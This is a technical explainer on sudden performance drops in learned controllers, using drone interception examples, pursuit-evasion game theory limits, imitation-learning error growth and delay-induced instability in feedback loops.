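# Performance cliffs in learned agents under faster opponents and shifted conditions, and how to find them before deployment

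## What a performance cliff is and how it is described

A performance cliff is a steep fall in an automated controller's success rate after a small change in its working conditions. A drone that catches nearly every target at one speed may miss nearly every target that flies slightly faster, and a robot arm that sorts objects reliably may start dropping them after a technician remounts its camera. Cliffs are a particular concern with controllers that learn their behaviour from data, because no engineer has written down the conditions under which that behaviour holds, so someone has to find them by experiment.

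The policy of such a controller is the learned function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a policy that steers a small fixed-wing aircraft towards hostile drones. The policy is a neural network that runs fifty times a second. It takes in an estimate of the target's position from a single nose camera, along with the interceptor's speed, attitude and control-surface positions, and outputs a throttle setting and three control-surface commands. A rollout is one complete run, from the start until success, failure or the time limit. The interceptor succeeds if it comes within 3 metres of the target, the distance at which the designers assume an explosive charge would destroy it.

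### How a policy learns, and where anyone has checked it

Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained their policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The policy acts, the simulator computes what happens to both aircraft, and a formula converts the result into a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The reward rises when the interceptor closes the distance to the target or keeps it in view, and falls when the interceptor rotates violently or comes near a stall. Interception adds a bonus that shrinks as time passes.

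Simulators are popular for this work because a computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, faster than real time, without damaging real ones (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*). In the other common approach, people or an existing controller demonstrate the task many times, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded observation.

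Training shapes the policy only in the situations that come up during training. In other situations, the network still turns any camera image into a command, but nothing in training has tested whether that command is a good one. Engineers can widen the range of tested situations by varying the simulator's sensor noise, delays or friction from rollout to rollout, a practice called domain randomization, but the range will still have limits.

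Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well one policy does in the two. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. In their battery example, the voltage of a real battery sags under heavy load, so the motors deliver less torque than the policy expects. Simulators rarely model this, and the omission is directly relevant to cliffs because it hurts most when the robot works at the limit of its performance.

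Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trace every such shift to a change in at least one of five components: where rollouts start, how the agent observes the world, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and how the reward works. For an interceptor, a new launch position would change where rollouts start, a fogged lens how it observes the world, a sluggish rudder how its actions are carried out, and a faster target how the world responds. They tested three standard learning algorithms on small grid worlds, and none did best under every kind of change. They conclude that a claim of robustness covers only the changes tested.

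Routine tests often differ very little from the conditions an agent was trained on. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that the test conditions in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, closely resemble its training conditions, and adds controlled shifts for that reason. A high score on the original tasks is therefore evidence mainly about performance under familiar conditions.

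Models that score equally under familiar conditions can behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed this with models produced by the same training procedure. In one experiment they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random numbers that initialised the final stage of training. The networks performed much alike on the standard test set. On photographs from a type of camera absent from training, their accuracy varied more, and the difference in sample size did not easily explain the wider spread. The networks diverged because many different networks can do equally well on the training conditions, and training does not select for the ones that would also cope with new conditions. These were image classifiers, which make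 one judgement at a time and control nothing, but the same explanation applies to policies.

### The success curve and its two numbers

Describing a cliff requires a shift parameter, which is a single measure of how far conditions have moved, such as target speed, friction or sensor delay. The success curve plots the success rate against this parameter, and two numbers summarise most such curves. The threshold is the parameter value at which success crosses a stated level (50% unless another is given). The transition width is the range of parameter values over which success falls from 90% to 10%.

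Psychologists have long described human perception the same way, with a curve that relates, for example, the brightness of a spot to how often an observer detects it. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, prefer a width to a slope because it has the same units as the threshold and is easier to interpret. Their width runs from 5% to 95%, which makes it about a third larger than the 90-to-10 width on the common logistic curve. They also rescale the curve to allow for lapses, which are errors that occur however easy the stimulus is. Controllers have lapses too, for instance when the camera loses a slow, otherwise easy target. A policy whose success rate never exceeds 85% has no 90% point, so its width has to come from a rescaled curve.

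Two hypothetical interceptors, A and B, trained against targets flying at 30 m/s, and both succeed 95% of the time at that speed. A's success rate falls by 5 percentage points for each extra metre per second of target speed. B's stays at 95% up to 33 m/s, then falls by 80 points by 34 m/s.

| Target speed (m/s) | Success of A | Success of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 95% |
| 31 | 90% | 95% |
| 32 | 85% | 95% |
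| 33 | 80% | 95% |
| 34 | 75% | 15% |
| 35 | 70% | 0% |
| 39 | 50% | 0% |

A's threshold is 39 m/s and its transition width is 16 m/s. Only B, with a threshold of about 33.6 m/s and a transition width of 1 m/s, has a cliff.

A test at 30 m/s does not distinguish A from B. Even ten thousand rollouts at that speed would measure each success rate to within half a point but would not show how it changes with speed. A slightly wider test can mislead. A buyer who tested every speed from 30 to 33 m/s would find B equal or better throughout and choose it. If the enemy then turned out to be 1 m/s faster than the buyer estimated, the success rate would fall by 5 points with A and by 80 with B.

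How narrow a fall must be to count as a cliff is partly a matter of convention. Its width should be small compared with the range over which the policy works, so a fall over 1 m/s is a cliff for a drone that copes with a 20 m/s range of speeds but an ordinary decline for one that copes with a 2 m/s range. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026), which studies language-model agents, instead requires a drop of more than 30 points between neighbouring test settings. This rule is easy to apply, but the result depends on how far apart the settings are. Interceptor A, for example, would qualify if its testers tried only speeds 7 m/s apart.

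Someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know its operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the policy meets its required success rate. If the requirement is 80%, A's envelope ends at 33 m/s and B's at about 33.2 m/s. These limits are nearly the same, but the policies differ in how much their performance drops beyond them. An evaluation that misses the drop makes the envelope look larger than it is. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that policies can then appear ready for deployment even though small changes in the scene make them fail.

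Several conditions vary at once in practice, so the single threshold becomes a surface called the failure boundary. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, defines it as the set of conditions where expected success is 50%, and fits a formula for it using a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. The friction coefficient at the boundary is (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m), where m is the object's mass in kilograms. This gives about 0.56 at half a kilogram and about 0.82 at one kilogram. Friction that is sufficient for the lighter object can therefore be too low for the heavier one, so the thresholds for friction and mass depend on each other. Kim's controller was scripted rather than learned, but the same definition applies to a learned policy.

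Some real policies resemble A and B at the point where they tie. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released robot policies in simulation, on LIBERO and on a modified version of it. Two of them, π0.5 and FastWAM, scored 96.52% and 96.55% on the standard tasks, but 70.63% and 44.65% when the camera viewpoint changed. The ranking also depended on what changed. When the test altered the robot, π0.5 and FastWAM scored 75.12% and 72.04%, while a third policy, GR00T-N1.7, fell to 38.40% despite having a higher standard score than either (97.88%). These results show that policies with similar standard scores can perform very differently under changed conditions. However, the scores under each type of change are averages over many altered scenes, so they don't show how performance declines as the change grows. Determining whether FastWAM has a cliff or a gradual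 decline would require a test that moved the camera in small steps.

### Three possible sources of a sharp drop

If a careful test finds a narrow transition, the transition may have any of three causes, which call for different responses.

Performance may fall because the shift parameter has passed a physical limit beyond which no policy could succeed. For example, an interceptor cannot catch a faster target that starts ahead of it and flees in a straight line. Retraining cannot help in such a case, so the interceptor must be faster or start from a better position.

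A cliff may mark a policy limit, the point at which one particular trained policy fails, which can come well before the physical limit. A different policy on the same hardware would succeed there, and more or better training may help. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) shows the gap between the two limits in flight experiments. The researchers trained policies with speed capped at 3, 4 and 5 m/s and with no cap, where peak speeds reached about 6.5 m/s. In simulation, policies that received exact information about the aircraft's state kept high success rates throughout, so the manoeuvres were physically possible. Policies that had to work from camera images, and had learned by imitating the well-informed ones, fell further behind as speed rose. This is probably partly because the camera delivers 60 images a second, so the aircraft travels about 11 centimetres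 between images at 6.5 m/s, compared with 5 centimetres at 3 m/s. Because the shortfall grew progressively, these results show that a policy limit need not be a cliff, and why it sometimes is one requires a separate explanation.

The drop may instead come from pass/fail scoring. With a success radius of 3 metres, an approach to 2.9 metres counts as a complete success and one to 3.1 metres as a complete failure. If the typical miss distance grows from 2.5 to 3.5 metres as targets get faster, and varies little from run to run, the success rate can fall from nearly all runs to nearly none while the flying gets only slightly worse. The drop still matters if the radius is the reach of an explosive charge, because the target survives at 3.1 metres. If the radius is arbitrary, a continuous measure such as miss distance gives a fairer picture of what changed.

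Scoring can also make a deteriorating policy look sound. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) compared the policies π0.5 and VLANeXt on LIBERO's longest tasks under altered backgrounds, cameras, robots and sensors. π0.5 succeeded more often in each case, but its movements became jerkier by a larger margin than VLANeXt's, which success rates alone would not show.

These sources can also occur together. In the training simulator of van Hamersveld and colleagues, a rollout ends in failure if, among other things, the interceptor stalls, goes four seconds without detecting the target, or runs out of time. If such failures become more common as targets get faster, some may come from the interceptor's lack of speed, a physical limit that would handicap every controller, and others from steering that a better policy would have avoided. The time limit is a scoring rule, and a longer one might turn some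 of the failures into successes. Running several controllers on the same simulated aircraft helps to distinguish these causes. Van Hamersveld and colleagues did this with two classical guidance laws, which their learned policy outperformed under most conditions.

If one controller succeeds reliably under given conditions, those conditions are within the physical limit. Even if every controller tested fails, the conditions may still be within the limit, because a better controller may exist. Proving that they are beyond it requires an argument from the mechanics of the chase. To detect a scoring effect, testers have to record something more detailed than success or failure, such as the miss distance in every rollout.

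### When an opponent chooses the conditions

Weather, wear and lighting change independently of whether a policy can cope with them, so an average over the expected conditions is a reasonable summary of performance under these disturbances. An opponent is different because it can choose the value of the shift parameter.

Suppose past records for the two interceptors show 98% of targets flying at 30 m/s and 2% at 35 m/s. Averaged over those records, A succeeds 94.5% of the time and B 93.1%, a gap that few buyers would worry about. Now the opponent learns that the faster flights tend to get through and sends every drone at 35 m/s. A's success rate drops to 70% and B's to zero. Neither policy has changed, and both averages were correct for the recorded mix of speeds, but the opponent was able to change that mix.

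If p(x) is the policy's success rate under condition x, the usual test estimates the average of p(x) over a fixed distribution of conditions. Against an opponent who knows the policy's weaknesses, the relevant figure is the lowest p(x) among the conditions the opponent can create. The outcome can therefore depend on conditions that make up 2% of the test data, or none of it.

Opponents are limited in how much they can change their flight, because extra speed requires a stronger engine or a lighter payload and a sharp turn lengthens the route. A cliff is therefore more useful to an opponent than a slope with the same score at the usual speed. The opponent has to fly 9 m/s faster than usual to bring A down to 50%, whereas B fails most of the time after an increase of 4 m/s. Existing drones differ in speed by much more than either increase. Van Hamersveld and colleagues give speeds of up to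 150 km/h (about 42 m/s) for typical surveillance drones and above 250 km/h (about 69 m/s) for Shahed-type attack drones.

An opponent also doesn't have to choose a fixed value in advance. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* distinguishes static shifts, which the tester fixes before the policy starts, from runtime interventions, which depend on what has happened so far in the rollout. A target that turns only after the interceptor has committed to a line of approach is a runtime intervention. A success curve measured against targets at constant speed would not show how the interceptor handles that turn.

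## Speed limits that no pursuit policy can overcome

Geometry can sometimes prove that a pursuer cannot guarantee a catch, which no number of failed tests can do. Such proofs use the theory of differential games, which the mathematician Rufus Isaacs founded in the early 1950s. In a differential game, two players steer continuously with opposite aims, such as capture and escape, and the theory works out what happens when both steer as well as their speed and turning ability allow. If the evader can escape whatever the pursuer does, the limit holds for every pursuit policy, whether an engineer wrote it or a network learned it. A pursuer may still catch opponents that steer badly, so catches beyond this limit are evidence that the test opponents were weak.

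### One pursuer and a time limit

The simplest chase has one pursuer and one evader on an open plane, with fixed top speeds v_p and v_e and the ability to turn instantly. If the pursuer always heads straight at the evader, the distance between them shrinks at a rate of at least v_p − v_e. If the evader runs directly away, the distance can't shrink any faster than that. When both move optimally from a starting distance d, capture therefore takes d / (v_p − v_e).

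This time grows without bound as the two speeds approach each other. With unlimited time, the threshold is a speed ratio of 1. *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2021) confirms that a single pursuer cannot force capture of a faster evader.

A time limit T lowers the threshold. The pursuer succeeds only if the initial distance d is at most (v_p − v_e)T, so the critical speed ratio is 1 − d/(v_p T). Suppose the pursuer flies at 10 m/s, starts 20 m behind and has 10 seconds. It must gain 2 metres every second, so it can catch an evader flying at up to 8 m/s, a speed ratio of 0.8. An evader flying at 8.1 m/s is still slower than the pursuer, but catching it would take 10.5 seconds. Doubling the time limit raises the critical ratio to 0.9, and allowing 100 seconds raises it to 0.98.

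A time limit set by the battery is a physical limit, while one chosen for convenience produces a scoring effect. *Range-Limited Pursuit-Evasion* (Weintraub, Von Moll and Pachter, 2023) studies a faster pursuer with limited range and describes how the limit changes both players' best strategies, with and without a capture radius. For straight flight, a range R allows a flight time of R/v_p, and a capture radius c shortens the distance the pursuer has to make up, so the critical ratio becomes 1 − (d − c)/R. With a range of 100 m and a capture radius of 2 m, the critical ratio in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.82.

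The evader's course matters even more than the capture radius. While the pursuer uses up its 100 m of range, an evader at 8 m/s covers 80 m. The evader is therefore safe from any starting distance above 20 m if it flies directly away, but in danger from as far as 180 m if it flies straight at the pursuer without turning. *Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (Chapman, Weintraub and colleagues, 2025) derives the shape of this danger zone for a pursuer that has to turn before it can fly straight. *Safe Navigation in the Presence of Range-Limited Pursuers* (Chapman, Von Moll and Weintraub, 2025) examines how much an evader on its way to a destination gains from knowing more about such pursuers.

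### Surrounding a faster evader

A group of slower pursuers may be able to catch a faster evader by blocking its escape routes. A construction called the Apollonius circle gives how much one pursuer can block.

Suppose the evader holds a straight course, and a pursuer starts at a distance r from the evader. They can meet at any point that both reach at the same moment, where the pursuer's distance travelled divided by the evader's equals v_p/v_e. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2020) write this ratio as λ in *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader*. The points with this ratio of distances form a circle. For a slower pursuer, the circle's centre lies beyond the pursuer as seen from the evader, r/(1 − λ²) from the evader, and its radius is rλ/(1 − λ²). With a pursuer at 8 m/s, an evader at 10 m/s and 10 m between them, the centre is 27.8 m from the evader and the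 radius is 22.2 m.

The pursuer can intercept the evader on any straight course that crosses the circle. The outermost blocked courses just touch the circle, and the sine of the angle between each of them and the line to the centre is the circle's radius divided by the evader's distance from the centre. That ratio is λ for any starting distance r, so a pursuer 10 m away and one 10 km away both block all headings within arcsin(v_p/v_e) of the direction from the evader to the pursuer. In the example, this is 53 degrees on either side.

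Evenly spaced pursuers close every straight escape only if the angles they block add up to at least a full circle. For n pursuers, this requires n·arcsin(v_p/v_e) ≥ π, so the critical speed ratio v_e/v_p is 1/sin(π/n).

| Pursuers | Angle each must block | Critical speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 1.000 |
| 3 | 120° | 1.155 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.414 |
| 6 | 60° | 2.000 |
| 12 | 30° | 3.864 |

Fang and colleagues illustrate the condition with two simulated chases by three pursuers. At a speed ratio of 1.25, the pursuers could block only 319 of the 360 degrees, and the evader escaped. At 1.11, they blocked every direction after 9 seconds and caught it. But this capture depended on the evader's fixed steering rule, which responded mainly to the nearest pursuers. The published starting positions left a gap of about 60 degrees, and the evader would have escaped if it had run straight through.

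If capture means reaching the evader's exact position, a faster evader can swerve to escape even when the pursuers have closed every straight path. Fang and colleagues cite a proof by Chernous'ko that such an evader can avoid capture by any number of slower pursuers. Ibragimov and Tursunaliev (2026), in *Evasion Differential Game of a Faster Evader from Multiple Pursuers*, prove the same for a model in which every player also drifts towards a fixed point, even if the pursuers surround the evader at the start. Their evader runs in one direction until a pursuer comes within a set distance. It then sidesteps, keeping its sideways speed slightly above the pursuer's, and resumes its course. The set distance shrinks with each approach, and m pursuers can force at most m(m + 1)/2 approaches, or six for three pursuers.

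This escape requires the evader to respond instantly to a pursuer's velocity and to slip through gaps that may be arbitrarily small. Real drones have a wingspan and interceptors carry a net or an explosive charge, so how far the theorem applies depends on the capture radius. In the circle calculation, a capture radius c widens the blocked angle on each side by arcsin(c/r), the angular radius of the capture zone as seen from the evader. Three pursuers with a capture radius of 1 m, each 10 m from the evader, can block every straight escape up to a speed ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.155. At 20 m the limit is 1.19, so it now depends on where the pursuers start.

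With enough pursuers, the speed limit disappears. If neighbours in a ring are less than two capture radii apart, their capture zones overlap and form a closed fence. No evader inside can cross it at any speed, and the pursuers can shrink the ring as slowly as they like. Fang and colleagues guarantee capture under a stricter spacing rule, two capture radii multiplied by v_p/v_e. They simulate twelve pursuers in a ring of radius 10 with a capture radius of 3.1. Those pursuers start 5.2 apart, so their capture zones already overlap.

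### A fast pursuer that cannot turn sharply

The analysis so far assumes that both players can turn instantly. In Isaacs's homicidal chauffeur game, a car with a minimum turning radius chases a slower pedestrian who can change direction at will. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* cites Isaacs's 1951 report for the RAND Corporation and notes that researchers often use the game as an unclassified proxy for missile defence.

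The pedestrian's best defence is to wait until the car is close and then step aside, inside the car's turning circle. The car overshoots and has to come round again. Whether this works every time depends on two ratios: β, the capture radius divided by the turning radius, and γ, the speed ratio. Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, a Stanford thesis that maps the solutions for all values of the two ratios, derives the condition from a pair of curves that Isaacs called barriers. The barriers extend from either side of the car's capture zone and move with the car. They just meet when

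β = γ·arcsin γ + √(1 − γ²) − 1,

with the angle in radians. If β is larger, the barriers stay apart and the car can catch the pedestrian from any starting position. If β is smaller, they enclose a region in front of the car. The car catches a pedestrian who starts inside this region, but one who starts outside it can escape forever.

For a car that drives at 10 m/s with a turning radius of 10 m and a pedestrian who runs at 5 m/s, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.5 × 0.524 + 0.866 − 1, or 0.128, so the car needs a capture radius of about 1.28 m. Against a pedestrian running at 8 m/s, it needs 3.42 m. With a capture radius of 2 m, the same car is guaranteed to catch only pedestrians who run at up to about 0.62 times its speed. If its capture radius exceeds 0.571 times its turning radius, it can catch any pedestrian slower than itself.

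Merz shows that even where capture is certain, the time to capture is discontinuous across a barrier. The car catches a pedestrian on one side of the barrier in a single pass, but has to turn away and come back to catch one just across it. Driving a full circle of 10 m radius at 10 m/s takes 6.3 seconds, which gives an idea of the size of the jump. If the time limit falls between the two capture times, moving the start by a few centimetres can turn success into failure with no change in speed.

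Merz lists the game's main simplifications: constant speeds, motion in a plane, no delay in either player's response and exact knowledge of the other's position. Constant speed is the most restrictive for a robot or drone that can brake. Xiong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamics Perspective of Pursuit-Evasion Games of Intelligent Agents*, simulated players that have to accelerate and brake against drag. In one set-up, the evader's top speed was 0.6 of the pursuer's. A scripted pursuer that always thrust at full power towards the evader failed to catch it, because the evader turned aside at close range. A pursuer trained by reinforcement learning slowed before turning, and caught the scripted evader in 3.7 seconds and a learned evader in 4.0. The scripted pursuer's failure looked like a physical limit but was caused by its policy. A better evader might still escape from the learned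 pursuer.

If the evader also has a minimum turning radius, the problem becomes the game of two cars, which *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) presents as a variation on the homicidal chauffeur game. The two-car game is a closer match for a fixed-wing interceptor chasing a fixed-wing drone, since neither aircraft can turn on the spot.

### Walls, goals and limited sensing

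Walls usually favour the pursuer because they remove escape routes. In the extreme case of a dead-end corridor slightly narrower than two capture radii, a pursuer that advances down the middle catches any evader inside, however fast it runs. In less extreme spaces, the effect depends on the details. In *To the problem of Chernous'ko*, Petrov and Shchelchkov (2012) consider an evader confined to a region with flat walls and chased by a group of pursuers, some as fast as it is and others slower. They derive conditions under which the slower pursuers do not affect whether the evader can escape.

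On a map with a finite number of positions, such as a street network, a computer can find the limit exactly. *R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the positions that count as capture and works backwards, marking every position from which the pursuers can force a marked one. The paper proves that no pursuit strategy can catch the best evader from a starting position that remains unmarked. On a loop of streets, for example, one pursuer can follow an equally fast evader forever, but a second pursuer coming the other way traps it.

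A goal that the evader has to reach can help the pursuer more than walls do, because the pursuer no longer has to catch the evader in open space. Suppose a defender is 10 m from a station small enough for its capture radius to cover, and the attacker is 50 m away. The defender arrives first unless the attacker is more than five times as fast. The same comparison of arrival times determines whether a slower interceptor can stop a jet-powered drone on its way to a known target. Akinmolayan, Josyula and Casbeer (2026) rely on this advantage in *Adaptive Interception in Dynamic Domains*, where defenders with a top speed of 9 m/s guard two stations against attackers capable of 11 m/s.

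When the evader is slower than the pursuer, the Apollonius circle surrounds the evader and separates the places each player can reach first. *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* gives the pursuer a strategy that keeps the capture arbitrarily close to the initial circle, so the evader cannot reach a goal well outside it. The result does not carry over to chases with obstacles, a capture radius or more complex dynamics, because the circle no longer marks that boundary.

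Limited sensing lowers the evader speed at which a pursuer can guarantee capture. In *A pursuit game with range-only measurements*, Bopardikar, Bullo and Hespanha study a pursuer that can measure its distance to the evader but not the direction, with the players moving in turns. Their strategy guarantees capture on a plane when the evader's longest step is less than half the pursuer's. With full information, the pursuer would only need to be faster than the evader. The one-half limit comes from their proof, and a better strategy might raise it.

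If the pursuer's sensor range is short, the evader can hide outside it. *Optimal Evasion from a Sensing-Limited Pursuer* (2024) finds that, under some conditions, the best evader passes extremely close to the edge of the pursuer's sensing range and then moves behind it. In a related game, a slower evader tries to leave the detection range of a fast pursuer that has a minimum turning radius. *The Surveillance-Evasion Game of Degree* shows that a barrier like the one in the homicidal chauffeur game appears once the detection radius is large enough. When the evader moves at half the pursuer's speed, the paper's formula puts that threshold at about 3.7 times the minimum turning radius.

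The pursuer may also misjudge the evader's speed. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) models a pedestrian who starts slowly and speeds up later, while the car has to infer the pedestrian's top speed from what it has seen. In the paper's calculations, this delays capture for longer than running at full speed throughout from some starting positions, but brings no advantage from others.

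### What random starting positions do to a limit

Each of these limits is perfectly sharp when the starting position is fixed and both players are ideal. Tests usually vary the starting position between rollouts, which affects the limits differently.

Varying the starting distance turns the sharp cutoff set by the time limit into a slope. In the earlier example, the pursuer moves at 10 m/s and has 10 seconds to catch the evader. If the starting distance instead varies evenly between 10 and 30 m and the evader flees directly away, a perfect pursuer catches every evader at speeds up to 7 m/s, half at 8 m/s and none at 9 m/s. The threshold is still a speed ratio of 0.8, but the transition width has grown from zero to 1.6 m/s. This width is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of starting distance, divided by the time limit. A limit of 100 seconds would move the threshold to 0.98 and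 shrink the width to 0.16 m/s, so a longer test brings the curve closer to the jump at equal speed.

That jump also occurs when starting positions are random. On an open plane with unlimited time, one pursuer catches every slower evader but cannot catch a faster one that starts outside the capture radius and runs directly away. Adding pursuers makes the drop slightly more gradual. If three pursuers start in random directions from the evader and capture requires an exact hit, they block every straight escape in about 25% of cases just above equal speed, 4% at a speed ratio of 1.05 and none beyond 1.155. That last value is the critical ratio for evenly spaced pursuers, so with random starts most of the drop happens well below it. With a capture radius, the steepness of the drop also depends on the starting distances.

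The chauffeur's limit stays abrupt for a different reason. According to Merz's equations, the barriers at the critical ratio meet γ turning radii ahead of the car, which is 6.2 m for the car with a turning radius of 10 m and a capture radius of 2 m. If all starts are at least 20 m away and time is unlimited, the car goes from guaranteeing capture from every start to guaranteeing it from none as the speed ratio passes 0.62. A time limit would make this drop more gradual, because distant starts would begin to fail at lower speed ratios.

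Testers can compare a learned policy with the curve from these calculations. In the 10-second test, a perfect pursuer would catch 75% of evaders moving at 7.5 m/s. If a trained policy on the same simulated vehicle catches only 10% at that speed, neither the evader's speed nor the time limit explains the 65-point gap.

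## Why a learned policy can fail abruptly inside the physical limit

A small change in conditions can make a trained policy perform much worse than a perfect pursuer through four mechanisms: errors accumulate over a rollout, the feedback loop becomes unstable, actuators reach their maximum output, or a pass mark turns a gradual change in the outcome into an abrupt switch from success to failure.

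### Errors that accumulate over a rollout

Suppose a rollout lasts T steps and the policy makes a fatal error at each step with probability ε, independently of the other steps. The rollout then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^T. Over 200 steps (four seconds for a controller running at 50 steps per second), the success rate falls from 82% at ε = 0.1% to 37% at 0.5% and 13% at 1%. In all three cases, a check of a single step would find no fatal error at least 99% of the time.

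Whether this formula produces a cliff depends on how quickly the error rate ε rises with the shift parameter. Success falls from 90% to 10% as ε rises from 0.053% to 1.14%, which is about a 22-fold increase, and this ratio is nearly the same for any long task. The fall spans about 4.5 m/s of target speed if each extra metre per second doubles ε, but only 1.3 m/s if each one multiplies ε by ten.

Real errors are seldom independent. A policy does better than the formula predicts if it recovers from its mistakes, and worse if they lead it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. Compounding errors are a particular danger for policies that learn from demonstrations, because an expert's recordings contain few examples of getting back on course. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting error can grow with the square of the horizon.

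Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result with its assumptions. The task lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The learner's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the learner can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can lead to penalties on up to T steps. With T = 200 and ε = 0.1%, the bound allows an extra penalty of 40 out of a possible 200. At ε = 0.5% it allows all 200 and so guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, but the extra penalty does grow quadratically with T in some problems.

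The growth can be slower if the learner also trains on its own mistakes. In the DAgger method of Ross and colleagues, the learned policy controls the system, the expert gives the correct action for each state it reaches, and the policy is retrained on all the data collected. If ε now measures error in the learner's own states, the learner does worse than the expert by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over afterwards. u is small when the expert can repair a mistake in a few steps, but it can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible, which makes the growth quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert during training.

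These results suit a game with a few buttons better than a robot, because they count any difference from the expert as a mistake. If the expert chose a throttle setting of 0.500, a setting of 0.501 is as wrong as a setting of zero. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that even an excellent imitator can have an ε of 1 under this definition. The three researchers instead measure the size of the error, and construct problems in which it grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. In these problems, the error in use is at least 1.05^H times the achievable error on the expert's data, apart from a constant factor and a ceiling. The 1.05^H factor is about 11 after 50 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

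The growth is surprising because disturbances in these systems die out exponentially fast, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it has. Any policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two.

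The result covers smooth policies that respond only to the current state, with any randomness independent of that state. Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated policies outside this class. Plain imitation accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy (which produces an action by refining random noise) did better, and executing actions in blocks of four or eight improved it further. Sending random commands, or none, gave larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than every learned policy, because the system was stable when left alone.

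### A feedback loop that loses stability

If each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a, an error of 1 mm becomes a^T mm after T steps. The error shrinks toward zero when a is below 1. When a is above 1, the final error is extremely sensitive to its value. Over 200 steps, a factor of 1.03 turns 1 mm into 37 cm, and a factor of 1.04 turns it into 2.6 m. If a rollout fails when the error reaches 1 m, raising the factor from 1.03 to 1.04 is enough to make it fail.

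Delay is a common cause of such growth. Take the simplest vehicle, one whose velocity follows its command exactly (control engineers call this an integrator), and a controller that responds to the error x it measured τ seconds earlier:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ).

The gain k is the correction in metres per second for each metre of error. At the edge of stability, the error follows a sine wave of constant amplitude. Its rate of change is a quarter of a cycle ahead of the error itself, and the delayed correction matches that rate only if the delay τ is also a quarter of a cycle. The correction and the rate of change must also have the same amplitude, which makes the angular frequency equal to k. A quarter of a cycle then lasts π/(2k), so the loop is stable only while kτ is below π/2.

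With a gain of k = 10 per second, the delay must stay below 0.157 seconds. In ten seconds, an oscillation shrinks to about 4% of its size if the delay is 10 milliseconds under this limit, and grows about fourteenfold if it is 10 milliseconds over. The limit depends on the controller's gain, and halving the gain on the same vehicle doubles the limit to 0.314 seconds. But a lower gain also makes the controller trail further behind a moving target. If the target drifts sideways at speed v, the controller trails it by a distance v/k, which at 2 m/s is 20 cm with the higher gain and 40 cm with the lower one. A controller that predicted the target's movement during the delay could avoid much of this trade-off.

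A faster opponent can push a pursuer over this threshold even if the pursuer's policy and delay stay the same, because the pursuer has to fly faster to keep up, which raises its gain. In a long tail chase, the pursuer flies at speed V towards the point where its camera last showed the target, R metres ahead. If the pursuer is y metres to one side, it turns by an angle of about y/R and reduces this offset at about Vy/R metres per second, so its gain is V/R. At a range of 2 m with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable above about 31 m/s, as long as the range changes slowly.

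In a neural network, the slope of the output with respect to the input, which varies with the input, acts as the gain. Training constrains that slope only near the training data. Tests of single actions can miss the consequences. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tested policies whose position readings had a persistent error, both in open loop, where a policy's actions do not affect its later readings, and in closed loop, where they do. No policy kept its open-loop protection in closed loop, and the policy that looked most robust in open loop was the most fragile in closed loop.

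Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices can prevent exponential growth of errors. In the first, action chunking, the policy chooses a block of actions and executes all of them before using a new observation. This works if the system is stable without feedback from the policy, as robot arms often are because a fast low-level controller already tracks the commanded position. The second practice, for systems that need feedback to stay stable, is to add noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so that the data include corrections. In simulated running, this method matched more elaborate ones that query the expert repeatedly.

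With chunking, the policy cannot react to an opponent until the current chunk of actions ends. A chunk of eight actions at 20 per second lasts 0.4 seconds, during which a target that swerves at 10 m/s moves 4 metres sideways.

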